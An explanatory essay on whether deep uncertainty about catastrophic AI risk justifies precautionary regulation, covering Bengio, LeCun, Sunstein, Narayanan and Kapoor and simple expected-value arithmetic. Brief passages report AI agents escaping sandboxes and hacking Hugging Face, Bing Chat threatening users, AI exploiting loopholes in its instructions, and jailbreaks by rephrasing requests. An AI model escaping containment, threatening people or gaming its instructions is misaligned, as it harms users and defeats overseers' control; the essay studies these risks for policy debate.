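# Does deep uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk justify precautionary regulation now?

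## What does it mean to regulate AI as a precaution?

Precautionary regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means government rules adopted before anyone has shown that the danger they address is real. Here the danger is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Leading researchers disagree unusually strongly about this risk. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argued in 2024 that not knowing the odds is itself a reason to act when so much is at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants concrete evidence of danger before governments restrict research. Both positions draw on an older argument about chemicals, medicines and pollution, which also produced most of the terms used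 in this debate.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Car accidents have known odds because they happen every day in broadly similar ways. An insurer can estimate next year's claims, and a transport ministry can estimate roughly how many lives a lower speed limit would save. Nobody can make such estimates for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count, the systems change from year to year, and some of the ways things could go wrong may not have occurred to anyone.

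Decision theorists distinguish risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Tanja Rechnitzer's *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "risk" when people know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, "uncertainty" when they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities, and "ignorance" when they cannot even list the outcomes. From here on, "deep uncertainty" covers both uncertainty and ignorance.

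In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But the survey collects opinions rather than counting past events, as crash statistics do, and the three scholars accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability.

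### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without proof. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. The standard wording of its weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Principle 15 applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and only to cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In those cases, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay.

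The strong form of the precautionary principle bars an activity until someone shows it to be safe. The United Nations came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" until people fully understand their potential harms. A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Wingspread statement does not exempt minor harms or mention cost.

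Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and some scientists suspect, but cannot show, that it could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under weak precaution, a government can require the company to test for that ability and report the results, but the model can be sold in the meantime. The company can argue that the tests cost too much for what they achieve, but it can't refuse them because the danger is unproven. Under strong precaution, the company can't sell the model until it proves the model safe. How strict this rule is depends on how much proof the regulator requires. Requiring literal proof would amount to a permanent ban, because no test can establish that a general-purpose system will never do serious harm in anyone's hands.

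Public argument tends to slide from one form to the other. When California's legislature took up a bill on frontier models in 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked it as precaution of the kind in which new technologies are "presumed guilty until proven innocent". That describes the strong form. It would be an odd description of a duty to report test results. (Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.)

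Weak precaution removes an excuse that people really use for not acting. Some critics call it trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that officials often disregarded early warnings because science had not yet proved the causal link. By the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that weak precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to prevent extinction. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. Even a binding duty to act would leave open what to do, because the measures must be "cost-effective", and that is hard to judge when the probability of the harm is unknown.

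### Sunstein's objection, and how far the reply goes

The best-known objection to the strong form comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who does not object to the weak one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and declining to regulate both create risks. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids both, along with every option in between.

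Long testing before a medicine is approved protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gives a less obvious example, the limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Keeping the limit at 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, cause more than 100 deaths a year. Cutting it to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending that much may itself cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. On a low-end estimate of one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, the stricter limit could cause up to about 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for that estimate, and researchers dispute the mechanism, but his argument requires only that such deaths be possible. If a speculative harm is enough to require the stricter limit, then the possibility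 of these deaths is enough to forbid it.

A ban on new frontier AI models might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a treatment for a common cancer or let developers in a country with looser rules take the lead. Sunstein thinks people overlook these drawbacks because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and because vivid dangers distract them from less vivid ones.

The usual reply is to limit when the principle applies. It leads to the paralysis Sunstein describes only if any risk, however small, triggers it and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations reserve precaution for severe dangers, and the case histories suggest that the two risks are seldom equal. Sunstein has come to accept much of this view, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) defends two narrower principles. One is that when a harm is irreversible and its size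 and likelihood are unknown, regulators should accept some loss now to keep the ability, or "option", to prevent it later. This could apply to open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, so withholding the parameters for some months of testing would delay its use but preserve the choice of whether to release it.

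The other principle covers catastrophes and calls for special precautions against the worst case. One reason for it is that people fail to appreciate the expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) of enormous losses. Another, which Sunstein (2006) adds in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, is that politicians delay precautions when the burdens are immediate and the benefits come long after they have left office.

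Acting too late may also be a worse mistake than acting too early. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the harms of waiting in a complex system often multiply, as they do in a pandemic, while the burdens of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test result, often only add up. In that case, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution. But nobody knows whether AI harms would spread this way.

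The reply works when the catastrophe lies mainly on one side. Sunstein attaches this caveat to both principles, noting that regulation can also cause irreversible harm and that removing the worst case sometimes creates more serious problems than it solves. A duty to test and report easily meets this condition because it is hard to think of a disaster that testing would cause. A long halt to development is harder to justify because, if advanced AI would help stop the next pandemic, a halt could also lead to catastrophe, and someone would still have to compare the two risks.

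### Precaution and innovation

Opponents of precaution have proposed their own principle, that regulators should assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. An industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has pressed the European Union to do this since 2013. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, developed the idea into an alternative to precaution. ITIF (2019) presented AI policy as a choice between enabling innovation and slowing or stopping it, and criticized policies "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

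Stated that starkly, the innovation principle does contradict precaution. In a weak form it only obliges regulators to count what society loses when a rule holds back something useful, and then the two fit together. Signal detection theory, the statistics of deciding on noisy evidence, shows how. A regulator can make two mistakes: restricting a harmless technology, or letting a harmful one through. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, it should impose a rule when the evidence is more than *T* times as likely to turn up if the technology is harmful as if it is harmless, where

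*T* = (chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of the rule if needless ÷ loss the rule averts if needed).

The regulator should act on almost any evidence when *T* is tiny, which is weak precaution, and let almost nothing hold the technology back when *T* is huge, which is the weak innovation principle. For values in between, the regulator benefits from watching and learning.

For illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is catastrophically dangerous and that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A ban would avert the whole loss but waste 1,000 units if the model is harmless. A reporting duty would avert only a tenth of the loss but waste only one unit if the model is harmless. *T* is about 10 for the ban and 0.1 for the reporting duty, so if the evidence points neither way (a ratio of 1), the regulator should require the reports but not impose the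 ban. Whether to be precautionary about AI therefore depends on the specific rule being considered. Herbosch (2026) reaches a similar preference from discrimination and liability law, rejecting both sweeping mandates and a hands-off policy in favour of narrow procedural duties such as documentation.

This arithmetic fails for strong forms of the two principles. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify any risk of extinction in effect gives extinction infinite weight, and someone who holds that speculative harm must never delay a concrete benefit does the same for the delay. No evidence will make them agree. Even for people willing to trade risks against benefits, deep uncertainty makes the inputs doubtful. If the 1% were one in ten thousand, *T* for the reporting duty would rise from 0.1 to about 10, and even this mild rule would have to wait for evidence. Nor can anyone list all the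 uses of a general-purpose model to estimate their value. The two weak principles are compatible, but people who accept both can still disagree about every actual rule.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

Experts were far apart on the risk when four of them debated it in Toronto on 22 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in AI development. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. A week earlier, LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I.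 could destroy humanity*, 2023).

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) summarized each speaker's case and openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Bengio had long believed superhuman AI was far off, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it possible within 5 to 20 years, which left little time to prepare. Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10% and argued that nobody was entitled to simply assume superhuman AI would be safe or impossible. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI would come, though important pieces were still missing. He expected engineers to make it docile and well-meaning users to have better systems than malicious users. Mitchell dismissed the threat as science fiction without scientific grounding, and thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

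LeCun compared the danger from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The two prominent researchers, speaking on the same stage, differed by a factor of at least ten million. With the invented costs used above, Tegmark's estimate of the AI risk would justify even the ban, while LeCun's would be too low to justify the reporting duty.

The audience voted before and after the debate. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion. In the full tally, which a reader copied from the organiser's page into the comments on von Wendt's post, support fell from 67% to 64% and opposition rose from 33% to 36%. These figures are uncertain because the voting system apparently broke down at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the second vote by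 email from an unknown number of people. The video of the debate shows 61% to 39% instead, and a blog post from the following week, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, has the opposing side gaining four points. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but this does not follow from a net swing of three points, since people may have moved in both directions.

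Even a perfect count would not tell us what the audience thought about regulation, because the motion was only about whether a threat exists. It also did not specify how likely a harm must be to count as a threat. A voter could accept the threat but oppose new rules, expecting them to fail or to push AI work abroad. Another could share Mitchell's doubts about extinction and still want strict rules against the harms AI causes today.

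## Is not knowing the odds a reason to act?

The debaters in Toronto could not agree on the odds, and nobody has found a way to settle them since. Bengio thinks governments should act anyway. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from July 2024, answers thirteen objections to worrying about advanced AI. The main argument has five steps:

1. The harm could be extreme, up to human extinction.
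2. Nobody knows how to make an AI that is smarter than people behave as its developers intend.
3. Nobody knows when such an AI will arrive. It could take decades or only a few years.
4. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, and sometimes decades.
5. So anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence.

Much of the argument depends on whether developers can control AI. They train a system and give it instructions rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and those instructions only approximate what they want to forbid. This causes no problem if the system can reach its goal without breaking any reading of the instructions. If it can't, Bengio expects a capable system to find a reading that permits what the developers meant to forbid, as teams of lawyers do for companies. Legislators can fix the law after a company finds a loophole, but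 they may not get many attempts against an AI smarter than the best legal team.

ChatGPT surprised Bengio and most other AI researchers. The next surprise could come even faster, because if an AI system matched the best AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of copies of it could work on building better AI.

This is a strong case against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show which rule to adopt. Someone could accept all five steps and still oppose a particular law because it would not work. The argument puts the burden of proof on people who say not to worry, but unlike strong precaution, it does not require developers to prove their systems safe before building them. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* from 2023 offers actual measures. It recommends "agnostic prudence" and lists monitoring, capability tests, licensing, reporting and audits. These suit any dangerous technology, though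 licensing is a much heavier burden than reporting. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, came closer to strong precaution when he left Google in 2023. He said companies should not scale AI up further until they understand whether they can control it, a remark The Free Press printed above the economist Tyler Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

### Pascal's wager and the 5%

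Pascal's wager is the argument that, because hell is infinitely bad, it is rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. Critics say some arguments about extinction use the same reasoning, in which a large enough loss lets any probability justify any sacrifice. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, notes that some scientists once suggested particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth. By this reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone would have been a reason to ban accelerators.

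Bengio replies that the probabilities for AI are not tiny. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. A patient would treat a 5% chance of dying in surgery as a real danger. The argument also doesn't depend on infinite losses, since AI could cause many finite disasters bad enough to justify precaution.

How worried researchers appear depends partly on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least roughly a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across wordings, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. In the 2024 round, more than half of 1,580 researchers did so, Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Critics have questioned the method, and the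 surveys' lead author defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Bengio concedes that these polls can't drive policy alone and deserve roughly the trust people give to economists' pooled long-term predictions. Policymakers also need arguments without numbers, such as thinking through what would happen if somebody gave a superintelligent AI a dangerous goal. Phillips-Robins similarly recommends that US agencies rely more on what comparable policies usually achieve when an estimate is noisier, and that they give a plausible case in words for any calculation that relies on a minute chance of an enormous loss. Bengio offers such a case, so if the 5% figure is meaningful, the comparison with Pascal fails.

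### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such numbers measure very little. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology the same month as Bengio's, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

Insurers estimate the odds of an event by counting similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have no record of asteroids wiping out humanity either, but they have a theory that lets them estimate the risk. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of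 large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

The best evidence for this view comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. A follow-up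 study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why forecasters' track records can't settle whose estimate to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does too, except that they report 1% for anything lower than that. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but the two records would look almost identical. It would take about 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

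If ε is the 1% floor, the forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of the events. On those, the honest forecaster gains only about ε per event in logarithmic score, so the average advantage over all events is about ε². Luck adds noise of about √(0.1/*N*) to an average over *N* forecasts. To distinguish the advantage from noise, *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 0.01.

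Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events, because their figure assumes a record made up mostly of ordinary questions. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%, so a test built from rare events would catch the error fairly soon. The test could not show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI. Their stronger argument, that AI catastrophe has no reference class, still holds.

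Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Logarithmic scoring imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons to underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think advocates of restrictions must justify their numbers.

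They still think people can usefully predict AI's test results or its economic and political effects, where forecasters can build a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes some questions closer to these, such as whether two more of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

### Who has to justify what

Bengio and his critics Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody has a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about who then has the burden of proof. Bengio places it on people who say not to worry, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others.

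The two critics take their rule from liberal political theory: a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, unlike a gambler betting on the Kentucky Derby. This matters most when a policy places a heavy burden on a few people. Their example is a restriction on open-weight models, which would require companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative risk.

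Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (September 2024) that this principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. Tokson admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater, and that regulation might still be wrong if its likely costs exceed its likely benefits.

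The principle as worded would rule out many ordinary laws, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them. A milder version would say that the more a rule takes from people, the better its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they say that satisfying every reasonable person is less important when an intervention has lower stakes. They also support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, chiefly ones that build resilience. Under the milder version, a ban on open-weight models needs a justification that the people who lose by it could accept, while a reporting duty needs much less.

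Tokson also thinks the risk is easier to estimate than the two critics allow. One can divide the catastrophe into parts, estimate the probability of each from history, and multiply the probabilities. One can estimate the chance of superhuman AI from the games and tests at which machines already beat people, and the chance that it pursues the wrong goals from cases such as a system that deleted all the data it was meant to sort. The species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out provide evidence about what would happen next.

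Bengio had proposed a similar calculation in 2023:

risk = *A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

Here *A* is the chance that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, *B* is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and *C* is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences hold. With invented values of 50% for *A*, 20% for both *B* and *C*, and 90% for *D*, the risk is 1.8%. If *D* is 99% instead, the risk falls to 0.18%. That difference comes from one judgement about untested defences, and it is about as large as the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. Dividing the problem up is useful because it shows people where they disagree, but each part is still a guess.

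The formula may also omit some dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot even list the possible events. They want teams to write detailed disaster scenarios, and insurance underwriters outside those teams to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers estimate the expected losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given a specified wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the uncertainty, but it would at least give officials an explanation to offer the public.

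### Planning for the worst case

If the probability estimates are this weak, perhaps regulators should decide without them. Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Phillips-Robins shows how this can go wrong. Regulators following maximin would reject a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a long-term danger to millions of patients.

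Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, often can't be used to choose between AI policies. A duty to test models does not make extinction impossible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the duty. Tokson writes that a rule is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", but reducing a risk means making it less probable, and maximin ignores probabilities. Tokson's argument therefore relies on expected value, with very rough numbers.

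Maximin is easiest to defend when nobody can give useful probabilities, the catastrophe is a serious possibility, and some affordable option would prevent it without risking another catastrophe. Few AI rules fit that description. A worldwide halt might prevent the worst outcome if every country complied, but it would be very expensive, and Sunstein's caveat applies because the halt might itself lead to a catastrophe.

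Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin a blunt tool when precaution is expensive, and describes a softer rule that also counts lost benefits. It scores each option as α × (worst case) + (1 − α) × (best case), where α runs from 0 (only the best case counts) to 1 (only the worst case counts). Suppose continuing AI development could lose 100,000 units at worst and gain 50,000 at best, while a halt scores zero either way. The rule favors a halt if α is above one third. If the best case is a gain of 900,000 units instead, α has to be above 0.9. The formula shows how pessimistic someone must be to want a halt, but no evidence can settle which α a government should use.

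Phillips-Robins would stop looking for a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. Even a regulator who does nothing is assuming that acting would do more harm than good, so every choice implies some probability of catastrophe. It may therefore be easier to ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a given regulation to be worthwhile.

### What a rule may cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units and a rule would remove 10% of the risk. The rule's expected benefit is then 10,000 units times the probability of the catastrophe. A rule that costs 1 unit breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, and one that costs 100 units breaks even at 1%. The table shows each rule's expected gain after costs, using the two medians from the 2022 tournament.

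| Rule | Breaks even at | Experts' median (3%) | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 unit | 0.01% | +299 | +37 |
| Costs 100 units | 1% | +200 | −62 |

The cheap rule passes on either group's median estimate, so the two groups could support it without settling their disagreement. The costly rule passes only on the experts' median. This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because an estimate can be far too unreliable to justify a ban and still be good enough to justify a reporting requirement.

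The example depends heavily on the assumed 10% reduction in risk, which is as hard to know as the probability. If the cheap rule removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would not break even until the probability reached 1%. The tournament figures are also an imperfect fit, because they forecast what will happen given whatever governments do, while the calculation requires the risk without the rule.

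The result reverses if the rule raises the risk, perhaps by driving development towards less careful companies or countries. If it adds 10% to the risk, the cheap rule loses 301 units on the experts' median and 39 on the superforecasters', so people who think the risk is higher should oppose the rule more strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, expects that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, and considers that harm tiny compared with the harm of regulating too little.

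A regulator does not have to be sure who is right. Suppose a rule will either cut the risk by 10% or raise it by 10%. At the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk, the cheap rule is worth having if it has more than about a 51% chance of helping. Even at the experts' median, the costly rule is worth having only if that chance is above about 67%, and at the superforecasters' median it is not worth having even if it is certain to help.

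### Does radical uncertainty favour going ahead?

Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, argues in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that ignorance is a poor reason to slow down. He says nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody can foresee what AI will lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future as unlikely, including extinction. One objection is that people wouldn't board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. Cowen replies that we cannot stay where we are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He thinks a pause would only exchange one unknown future for another, perhaps with fewer benefits and with China in the lead.

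The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen. Estimates based on the past depend on which cases one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Listing a hundred possible futures and giving each a 1% chance doesn't work either, because the answer would depend on how finely one divided the list.

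That shows we can't infer "it will be fine" from "we don't know". It doesn't answer Cowen's better point, that the consequences of pausing are unknown too. If we are equally uncertain about pausing and continuing, that uncertainty gives us no reason to pause.

But not knowing the odds is no reason to hurry AI development either. Cowen recommends taking "the plunge" because he thinks AI will bring immense benefits, it may prolong American leadership, and international agreements won't work. These are forecasts, and a radical agnostic has no basis for making them.

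Complete ignorance would not justify even a cheap rule. If a government had no idea whether a reporting duty would help or harm, the chance that it helps would be 50%, the expected benefit would be zero, and even a cost of 1 unit would be too much. But the government isn't completely ignorant about a reporting duty, which could plausibly prevent a disaster and would hardly cause one. That is enough to raise the chance that it helps above the 51% needed to justify the cost. A long pause is harder to justify because it has serious arguments on both sides and a much larger cost.

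Cowen doesn't seem to want complete inaction, since he has funded research on making AI safe. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* also lists him among the signatories of a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and displace many workers. He objects to slowing AI down, and his objection has not softened. In a March 2026 column in The Free Press, he warned that America's enemies would not put brakes on their own AI. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) complains that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. This complaint could count against a light rule that was likely to grow into a burdensome one, but it is about governments and has little to do with radical uncertainty.

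A government could also prepare to slow AI later without slowing it now. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that society should be "building the brakes" so that it can restrain AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. Cowen's argument against a pause is not a reason to oppose this preparation, unless being able to restrain AI tempts governments to do it too soon. The preparation will help only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it.

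## Should regulation wait for concrete evidence of danger?

LeCun thinks there will be plenty of time. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. Taylor reported him saying that AI will still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He thought it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". In general, he thinks governments should regulate what people use AI for and leave research and development alone.

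Regulators helped make jet engines safe. They certify an airliner before it carries passengers and investigate when one crashes. LeCun could accept both practices, since they apply to a finished product. The analogy with AI is weaker when it comes to learning from failure. Engineers can study a crash and fix the next engine, but a catastrophe of the kind Bengio fears might leave nobody to fix the next system. "Just don't build it" works only if developers recognise the danger beforehand and all of them then stop.

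### LeCun's case in 2026

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will never reach humanlike intelligence. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they had left some high school students depressed.

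That summer, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the sandboxes, or closed environments, where companies run them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

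Eleven days later, in Seoul, LeCun said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, also cites him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He expects progress to be gradual, so he doesn't think a superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take over. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

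Software is a large exception, because hacking requires skill with software. LeCun's comparison with jets also depends on somebody setting safety standards and making companies follow them.

His reasons suggest that he ought to change his mind if an agent escapes from a well-designed sandbox, if AI abilities jump suddenly, or if a model gives dangerous answers despite careful fine-tuning. Some evidence of the last kind already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

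Nobody can reasonably ask for evidence of the catastrophe itself. The newsletter Transformer made this point during the fight over California's 2024 bill, and urged people who want evidence-based rules to name the findings that would justify action. One such finding might be that a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. Naming a finding and the safeguard that should follow amounts to proposing an if-then commitment. People who refuse to name any finding are opposing regulation regardless of the evidence.

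### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review chaired by Bengio, called the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI's abilities advanced suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted this passage in full as a guide for the state's lawmakers.

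In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reworded both sides of the dilemma. They now warn that acting early could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm, and that waiting could leave society vulnerable. They no longer mention sudden leaps when they describe the dilemma. AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect, so the dilemma remains even if progress is gradual, which is LeCun's main reason for calm. Kapoor was one of the 2026 edition's writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report does not necessarily represent their views.

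Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also assumes that AI will progress mostly without large jumps, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It would put off addressing a risk only if foreseeable systems could not plausibly pose it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

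Waiting works only if the evidence arrives early enough for governments to make a rule before the harm occurs. If legislation takes 24 months after a model shows a dangerous ability, as Transformer supposes it might, that warning has to come at least two years before the harm.

How much this matters depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that a rule is worth 10,000 units if the danger is real, and that there is a 1% chance that it is. A rule that costs *c* units then gains 100 − *c* on average if the government adopts it now. If the government waits, it pays *c* only when the evidence arrives, and the average gain is

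0.01 × *q* × (10,000 − *c*),

where *q* is the chance that, if the danger is real, convincing evidence arrives in time. When the rule costs 1 unit, waiting is better only if *q* is above 99%. When it costs 50 units, waiting is better if *q* is above about 50%. A rule that costs 100 units only breaks even now, so any chance of timely evidence favours waiting.

This assumes that there are no false alarms and that a late rule works as well as an early one. It is still a fair defence of LeCun's position on expensive restrictions, but a poor one for cheap restrictions. Governments can also raise *q*. For the 100-unit rule, raising *q* from 50% to 70% is worth about 20 units, so a reporting duty that did this at a cost of 1 unit would be well worth it, even to someone determined to wait.

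### Who produces the evidence?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments which simply wait will get a biased sample of evidence, partly because much of it belongs to AI companies. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate, because an engineer's written warning can later help someone suing them. Lawyers therefore advise them to be careful about what they put in writing.

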